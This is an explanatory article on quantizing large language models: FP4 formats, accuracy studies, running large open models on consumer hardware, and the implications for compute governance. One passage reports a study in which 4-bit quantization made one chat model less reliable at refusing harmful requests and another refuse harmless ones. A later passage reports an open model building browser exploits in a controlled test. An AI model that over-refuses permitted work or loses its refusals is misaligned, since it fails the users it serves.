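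Power-of-two scales are simple for hardware but often fit a block's values badly. Suppose the largest value in a block is 7.5. The standard MXFP4 rule gives a scale of 1, so the largest value the block can store is 6, and the 7.5 is clipped to that. A scale of 2 would round it to 8 but double the spacing between representable values for the whole block. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.25, which stores the 7.5 exactly as 6 × 1.25. In general, it keeps the largest value of each block at close to FP8 precision, as NVIDIA explains in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

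The smaller blocks also help. In either format, a value smaller than about 1/24 of the largest value its block can represent rounds to zero. A block of 16 is less likely than a block of 32 to contain an outlier that makes its neighbours round to zero.

Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, tested both formats on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They quantized the activations as well as the weights, so that the chip could do the whole multiplication in FP4. Unlike weight-only quantization, this speeds up prompt reading too. They also designed MR-GPTQ, a version of GPTQ for these formats. It has three additions:

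1. It rotates each block of weights and activations to spread out large values. In the simplest case, the rotation replaces two numbers *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, so that 8 and 0 become 5.7 and 5.7. Rotating the weights and activations in the same way leaves their product unchanged.
2. It searches for scales that minimize the rounding error.
3. It rounds the columns with the largest activations first, but fixes the scales beforehand and restores the original column order afterwards. The reordering therefore doesn't slow the finished model, whereas the usual version costs 10 to 20 percent of its speed.

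For Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, school mathematics and language understanding were:

| Method | INT4 | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 73.1 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Round-to-nearest with rotation | 74.8 | 70.5 | 74.1 |
| GPTQ | 73.2 | 70.6 | 75.7 |
| MR-GPTQ | | 73.7 | 75.8 |

The 16-bit model scored 78.9, and FP8 with plain rounding scored 78.7. MXFP4 with standard methods loses more than a tenth of the original score, and MR-GPTQ recovers about half of that loss. Egiazarian and colleagues report that the remaining gap between MXFP4 and NVFP4 is 1 to 2 percent, though it is closer to 3 percent on this model. Large models do better, keeping up to 98 or 99 percent of their 16-bit accuracy in both FP4 formats.

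Rotation improves accuracy with MXFP4 but slightly reduces it with NVFP4 when combined with plain rounding. NVFP4 stores the largest value in each block almost exactly, and rotation removes that advantage by mixing the value into all the others.

FP4 isn't necessarily more accurate than 4-bit integers. The INT4 version in the table also takes 4.5 bits per weight, and with rotation it matches NVFP4 with plain rounding. When Egiazarian and colleagues put integers into NVFP4's layout of small blocks and FP8 scales, the hybrid scored 76.7 with MR-GPTQ, higher than either FP4 format. NVFP4's accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from its blocks and scales, and less from the uneven spacing of FP4 values. FP4's advantage is speed on chips that support it. With MXFP4, whole models ran up to 2.2 times as fast as in 16-bit on NVIDIA's B200 and nearly 4 times as fast on an RTX 5090.

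MXFP4 did better in a newer comparison. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) tested many combinations of rounding method, rotation and scale rule on six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When each format used its best combination, MXFP4 was more accurate on two of the models and NVFP4 on four. The combination affected accuracy as much as the format did. On average, rotating blocks of 32 raised MXFP4's accuracy by 1.17 points and lowered NVFP4's by 0.45.

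Frumkin and colleagues work at AMD, whose chips support MXFP4, and their main benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of common sense. On harder material, the older ranking of NVFP4 above MXFP4 holds. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4 percent in 16-bit, 82.7 in NVFP4 and 79.6 in MXFP4. Storing the activations in 6 bits while leaving the weights in MXFP4 raised the score to 85.7. Most of the MXFP4 loss on this test therefore came from storing the activations in 4 bits, and activations take up little memory when one person is using the model.

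### Models released in low precision

Some developers now quantize their own models before release. DeepSeek trained its V3 model mostly in FP8 and published the weights in that format in December 2024. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 with most of its weights in MXFP4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November with most of its weights as 4-bit integers. OpenAI and Moonshot used quantization-aware training, so the low-precision version is the original and no better 16-bit version exists.

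Training is also moving to lower precision. NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplications in NVFP4. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in FP8. Its average on two coding tests was lower, at 56.7 compared with 59.5 for the FP8 model. About 16 percent of the main layers stayed in 16-bit, and the training software kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

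Compressing these releases further saves less space. Converting a 16-bit model to 4.5 bits per weight makes it 3.6 times smaller, but the same conversion makes an FP8 model only 1.8 times smaller. A model already in MXFP4 would grow slightly. Shrinking it by even 30 percent would require going down to 3 bits, where accuracy losses become much larger.

### Accuracy at 8, 4 and 3 bits

When Meta released an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, many users doubted that it was as good as the original. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three Llama 3.1 models to find out what quantization cost. They tested FP8, which NVIDIA's Hopper and Ada Lovelace chips can multiply, and 8-bit integers, which also work on older ones. For 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations they used GPTQ with blocks of 128. The average scores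 on a set of difficult benchmarks, where 0 means guessing, were:

| Format | 8B weights | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 27.6 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 27.9 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| INT8 weights and activations | 28.0 | 40.5 | 47.9 |
| INT4 weights only | 26.5 | 40.6 | 48.2 |

FP8 caused no measurable loss of accuracy, even with round-to-nearest. The 4-bit versions lost about a point or less, about the same as 8-bit integers on the two larger models. Their losses on programming were similarly small. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, the 8B model solved 67.3 percent in 16-bit and 67.1 percent in 4-bit.

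These models answered fairly briefly. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so an early mistake has more opportunity to spoil the result. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming, using the best method for each setting:

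| Setting | 1.5B weights | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.9 | 74.5 |
| 8-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 49.7 | 64.2 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| 4-bit weights only | 47.4 | 63.9 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| 3-bit weights only | 38.1 | 58.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache | 38.4 | 52.9 | 67.4 | 72.2 |

The 8-bit models scored slightly higher than the originals, presumably by chance, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little. By that standard, 4-bit weights reduce accuracy very little. At 3 bits the losses are real, especially for the smallest model. Quantizing the weights, activations and KV cache all to 4 bits lowered the 7B model's score even more, by about 10 points, and the plain MXFP4 version of the 32B model lost 12 points.

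Accuracy falls first on difficult problems. With everything in 4 bits, the 32B model lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.4 points on a harder mathematics set and 4.2 points on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The AIME loss is only 5 of 120 problems, but losses rose with difficulty in other settings too. The way a model learned to reason also seems to matter. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME, while the 32B model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 10. This compares only two models, so the cause could be something else.

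Quantization could also slow models down by making them reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues found that 4-bit weights didn't lengthen answers, but 3-bit weights did, particularly for the smallest model. Even 3 bits can be worthwhile on a machine with limited memory. The 3-bit 32B model takes about 14.5 GB, the same as the 7B model in 16-bit, and scored about 17 points higher on a programming benchmark.

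At 2 bits the losses are much larger, as the tests of GPTQ and G2PTQ on Llama 3 8B showed.

Programming is a useful check because one wrong character can make a program fail. Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Quantize with Confidence?*, applied six 4-bit methods to two 7-billion-weight coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Their largest test has 1,140 Python tasks, and the share of tasks solved on the first attempt was:

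| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| AWQ | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| GPTQ | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| GGUF (Q4_K_M) | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| bitsandbytes | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| AQLM | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| QuIP# | 0.32 | 0.12 |

AQLM and QuIP# store groups of weights as entries in a codebook. QuIP# did significantly worse than the original on both models, and bitsandbytes did significantly worse on CodeLlama. The other losses were too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller tests are much noisier. On 53 Java tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder's score ranged from 0.32 with GPTQ to 0.60 with bitsandbytes, but neither differed significantly from the original's 0.45. A user who tries a few dozen prompts and decides one file is better than another is probably seeing the same kind of noise.

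Quantization can change the programs a model writes even when they are still correct. On one set of 190 Python tasks, all six quantized versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote longer and more complicated code, totaling 1,367 to 1,618 lines compared with 988 for the original. An automatic checker found no security problems in any version, including the originals, so it may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference.

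The studies disagree about whether GPTQ or AWQ is more accurate. Kurtić and colleagues found that GPTQ did better on open-ended tasks, scoring 67.1 percent on HumanEval with the 8B model against AWQ's 63.0 percent, and attributed its lead to better settings and calibration text. Liu and colleagues found that, at 4 bits, each method did better on two of their four model sizes. Careful quantization probably matters more than the choice between the two methods.

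### What perplexity and benchmark scores hide

Rounding to 4 bits does surprisingly little harm, given that every layer adds an error and passes it on to the next. To study this, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (*Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, 2026) rounded the weights of the 64-layer Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 and compared the activations with those of the original. The error each layer added tended to point in the opposite direction from the error it received, so the two partly cancelled. An untrained copy with random weights lacked this cancellation, and its final error was 5.5 times as large, even though its individual weights had lost about the same precision. Removing the cancellation from the trained model's middle layers nearly tripled its relative error.

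The model's last step also protects its most likely tokens from quantization error. To score each possible next token, the model compares its final row of activations with a stored row for that token. Quantization rotated the activations by about 12 degrees on average, but the angle to a typical token's row changed by only 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a rotation doesn't move the activations toward or away from any particular token's row.

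The quantized model lost only 0.43 points on average over six benchmarks, and its perplexity rose by about 2 to 4 percent, depending on the text. But its first choice for the next token differed from the original model's at 8 to 13 percent of positions. Perplexity can miss such changes for three reasons. It depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that came next in the text, so a swap between two other tokens may barely affect it. It is also an average, so improvements at some positions offset losses at others. And it is measured on existing text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. In a long calculation, a single different token can change the answer, which may partly explain why accuracy on hard mathematics falls before perplexity rises much.

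Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, separate two meanings of "lossless". A model is task-lossless if its benchmark scores stay within the variation that random sampling causes anyway, about 1 percent. It is distribution-lossless if the probabilities it gives to the next token are practically the same as before. They measure this by adding up, for every token *k*, the smaller of the original probability *p* and the quantized probability *q*:

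overlap = Σ min(*p*(*k*), *q*(*k*))

If the original model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the quantized model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. This means the two models could choose the same word at most 90% of the time when sampling. Helcig and colleagues require an average overlap of at least 0.99.

Giving sensitive layers more bits than others made it possible to meet the first standard with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model, and the second with 5 to 6. An ordinary 4-bit model can therefore match the original's benchmark scores while behaving measurably differently. Even with an overlap of 0.99, the wording can differ. If the chance of agreement were 99 percent at each token, independently of the others, two 100-token answers would be identical only about 37 percent of the time.

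The number of bits needed to meet the stricter standard also depends on whether the format stores a minimum or offset for each block, as Q4_1 and Q4_K do. If a block's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to cover −1.2 to 1.2 and wastes a sixth of its range. Its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid with an offset, so its average squared error is 1.2², or 1.44, times as large. On Llama 3.1 8B, grids with an offset reached an overlap of 0.99 at 5.5 bits per weight, while grids centred on zero needed 7 bits.

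Ordinary benchmarks don't measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their quantized versions. At 8 bits, none showed a significant change in how often it refused. At 4 bits with round-to-nearest, one model became less reliable at refusing, another became more cautious and also refused more harmless requests, and the third showed no significant change. Neither the number of bits nor the loss in predicting text indicated which way a model would shift. For the two models that changed, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M versions showed no significant shift, so the result for one 4-bit file does not necessarily apply to another file of the same model.

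## What quantization lets people run at home

Storing weights in 4 bits usually lowers a model's benchmark scores by about a point, so what a home user can run depends mainly on memory. Gaming cards have up to 32 GB of VRAM, while the largest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes even after quantization.

### How large a model fits on one card

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the limit with a simple sum:

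VRAM needed = weights + KV cache + overhead

The estimate assumes 4-bit files that average 0.54 bytes per weight. It allows 6.6 GiB (a GiB is 1.07 billion bytes) for the KV cache, enough for about 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 GiB for software overhead. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, which Epoch AI converts to 22.4 GiB. That leaves 13.8 GiB, or 14.8 billion bytes, which is enough for 27 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each. For the RTX 5090, a 32 GB card that cost under $2,500 at the time, the limit is about 40 billion weights.

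Repeating the sum with 2 bytes per weight gives the ceilings without quantization:

| Card | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | about 7B weights | about 27B |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | about 11B | about 40B |

With quantization, the largest model that fits is therefore nearly four times as big. The 16-bit ceilings are a little too low, because a smaller model also needs a smaller cache.

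All these numbers depend on how much text the model keeps in memory. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which by Epoch AI's estimate raises the cache to 15 GiB. The 4-bit ceilings then fall to about 11 and 25 billion weights. However, the RTX 4090 has slightly more memory than the estimate assumes. The dashboard in Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) shows 24.0 GiB, which would raise that card's ceiling from 27 to about 31 billion.

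### What the larger models were worth in 2025

Epoch AI then compared the best open models that fit on one card with the best models of any kind. The average lag depended on the measure:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
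| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

The index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so the three shorter lags are not independent. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in everyday use longer than measured. The lag based on users' votes is the longest, which fits that warning. However, the estimate leaves out models that run partly from ordinary memory, which biases it toward overstating the lag.

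The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of this progress came from quantization. This is not Epoch AI's own analysis, only a calculation from its table. An RTX 5090 could run models of up to 11 billion weights at 16 bits, and needed quantization for anything between 11 and 40 billion. The table below gives the best score in each group in August 2025 and the month when a proprietary model first beat it:

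| Measure | Best up to 11B | Beaten in | Best up to 40B | Beaten in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 42 | September 2024 | 53 | January 2025 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | June 2024 | 82 | December 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.6 | December 2024 | 74 | December 2024 |

Quantization brought the owner of an RTX 5090 about four and a half months closer to the frontier on the combined index and five and a half months closer on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, the 11-point gain did not reduce the lag, because OpenAI's o1 beat both scores when it came out. These scores are presumably for the models as released, so 4-bit copies would do slightly worse.

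Better training raised scores more than quantization did over the same period. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, scored 19 on the index. Ten months later, DeepSeek released a model of almost the same size that scored 42, a gain of 23 points with no increase in memory, compared with 11 points from moving to larger models. DeepSeek trained its small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, which Epoch AI lists among the main causes of the short lag.

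### Qwen3.8-27B on a single card

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is about the largest model that Epoch AI's formula allows on a 24 GB card. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* scores it 52, the highest of 135 open models with 4 to 40 billion weights. The median score is 9. The 52 isn't comparable with the 53 from 2025, because the index now uses different tests.

The 16-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B does not fit on any gaming card, but the 4-bit version takes about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. After 2 GB of overhead, that leaves about 5 GB for the KV cache on a 24 GB card and 13 GB on a 32 GB card.

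The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 TB a second from its memory, so by the bandwidth rule it can write at most 1,800 / 17, or about 106 tokens a second. Qwen3.8-27B can get past this limit with multi-token prediction, in which it predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so one read of the weights can yield more than one token. But this takes extra memory, and Tom's Hardware found that some programs could not fit it on some of the machines tested. The review's main point is that enough VRAM doesn't guarantee good performance. The software also has to start answering quickly and stay fast as the text gets longer, which matters most to people who want to use the model as an agent.

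The model also writes a lot. It used 160 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with a median of 43 million. At 106 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes just over three minutes.

How far such a model trails today's frontier is uncertain. As of late November 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, contained no estimate newer than August 2025 for consumer cards.

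Quantization also lets people fine-tune models at home. With QLoRA, which keeps the original weights in 4 bits, a 16 GB card can fine-tune a model whose weights alone would take 26 GB at 16 bits.

### The largest open models

The strongest open models are far too big for one card. Most of them are mixture-of-experts models, which split much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights and 896 experts per layer. Each layer uses 16 of its experts per token, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time. The computer therefore reads fewer weights and does less arithmetic per token, but it still has to store all the experts because the next token may need different ones.

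Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* offers very low-precision versions of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These versions give sensitive layers more bits than the rest. The 2-bit version is 84 percent smaller than the original and keeps about 82 percent "accuracy", while the 1-bit version is 86 percent smaller and keeps 76.2 percent. Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* lists the two files at about 245 and 223 GB, so the original must take about 1.5 TB.

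The 82 percent appears to be the share of positions at which the small model's top prediction for the next token matches the original's. It probably doesn't mean that the model solves 82 percent as many problems. The 4-bit Qwen3-32B that Chen and colleagues studied matched its original at 87 to 92 percent of positions and lost less than half a point on benchmarks. The loss at 82 percent is surely larger, but the match rate isn't enough to tell how much larger.

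Kimi K3 is harder to shrink because Moonshot already released most of it in MXFP4. qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, by a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares several versions:

| Version | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1,454 GiB | 1.35 |
| 1-bit, by Unsloth | 553 GiB | 1.88 |
| 1-bit, by qtum | 540 GiB | 1.92 |
| 1-bit, by qtum, with 64 experts per layer removed | 503 GiB | 1.96 |

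Quantization alone could not shrink Kimi K3 to the target of 512 GiB. The experts were already down to 1.56 bits per weight, and an even smaller type, which stores little more than each weight's sign, raised the perplexity to about 500,000. qtum instead deleted the experts that contributed least. Many experts processed very little of the calibration text. In one layer, the most used expert handled 57,948 tokens and the least used only 52. The deletion made no measurable difference to perplexity, although the test used only about 6,000 tokens. The perplexity was also so low, at 1.35, that the model has probably memorised much of the test text, so the comparison is a weak guide to other work.

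DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is easier to run at home because 196 billion of its 748 billion weights form a lookup table, from which the model needs only a few rows per token. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the table can therefore stay on an SSD. The rest of the smallest 1-bit version takes 122 GB, which just fits in a computer with 128 GB of memory. A slightly larger 1-bit version has the same top token as the original 88.2 percent of the time. Quantizing to 4 bits saves less than 2 percent of the space, because DeepSeek released the model in a mixture of FP8 and MXFP4.

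Axel Labs, a company that wants to sell machines for running AI privately, did not compress DeepSeek's release any further. It ran the full 510 GB model on a computer with one RTX 4090, a server processor and enough main memory to hold most of the weights. This result and those that Unsloth, one of its users and qtum reported for the other two models are:

| Model | Machine | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
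| GLM-5.2, 1-bit | Mac Studio with 256 GB of memory | 21.6 |
| GLM-5.2, 4-bit | two 96 GB workstation cards and 512 GB of main memory | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 1-bit | eight H100s and 2 TB of main memory | 6.8 to 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as released | one RTX 4090, using 468 GiB of main memory | 79 |

The user with two workstation cards had more expensive hardware than most people own and still called the speed very bad. Much of the 4-bit file had to sit in main memory, which is slower than VRAM, and reading a 12,000-token prompt took more than two and a half minutes. The Mac did better with a smaller file, partly because its processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory.

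In the DeepSeek test, the machine must have read only a small part of the model for each token. Reading all 510 GB each time at 79 tokens a second would require a bandwidth of 40 TB a second, twelve times that of an H100. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026), a Japanese summary of the test, adds that the average over 18 short requests was 43 tokens a second and that a 128,000-token prompt took 197 seconds to read. The machine has a consumer graphics card, but a server with nearly 500 GB of memory in use is not ordinary home equipment. Axel Labs hasn't released its software or given a price for the machine.

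People can also rent hardware instead of buying it. Thunder Compute, a cloud computing provider, charges $5.96 an hour for four 80 GB A100 cards, which are enough to run the 2-bit GLM-5.2. The 16-bit original would need about 20 of these cards and cost about $30 an hour at the same rate.

### Whether compute is still a barrier

Governments can try to control AI by restricting who may buy advanced chips or by monitoring large data centres. Some people argue that open weights undermine this approach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and quantization lets people run the model on hardware they already own, where no provider sees what they do with it.

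The strength of that argument depends partly on how good open models are. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. These figures cover open models of any size, most of which are too large for a gaming card, so they are weak evidence of what people can run at home. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about three months for open models of any size, compared with 6 to 12 months for those that fit on one card.

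Hacking is the misuse with the most direct evidence. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 performed as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months before. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A criminal who needs only a few such attacks could build them without a data centre.

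According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, users of open models keep their data to themselves, pay less and rely on a system that no provider can change or shut down. AISI wants governments to balance these benefits against the risk of misuse.

It's less clear that the dangerous models already run well at home. The cyber results are presumably for full-precision models, and the copy of GLM-5.2 that fits on a Mac Studio picks a different next token from the full-precision model almost a quarter of the time. Building an attack takes many steps, so these errors can add up. Someone who wants the full model can rent GPUs from a cloud company, but the company then has a record of the customer, so oversight of data centres can work again.

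Others argue that compute still matters because of scale. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek-V4 Pro on NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips, with each user receiving about 50. One chip can therefore serve more than 200 people or agents at once. In *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user running a smaller DeepSeek model on NVIDIA's Spark desktop hardware got a total of 66 tokens a second from three simultaneous requests, and performance became erratic with a fourth. Quantization helps both kinds of machine, so it doesn't close this gap. A company or government that wants to run thousands of agents still needs a data centre.

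Training is an even higher barrier. QLoRA can adapt a finished model at home, but training that model in the first place takes far more computing power than running it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, where Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are based. Chip rules can delay new models, though they can't take back those people have already downloaded. Home users would have to wait for a delayed model even if it could be quantized to run on their hardware.
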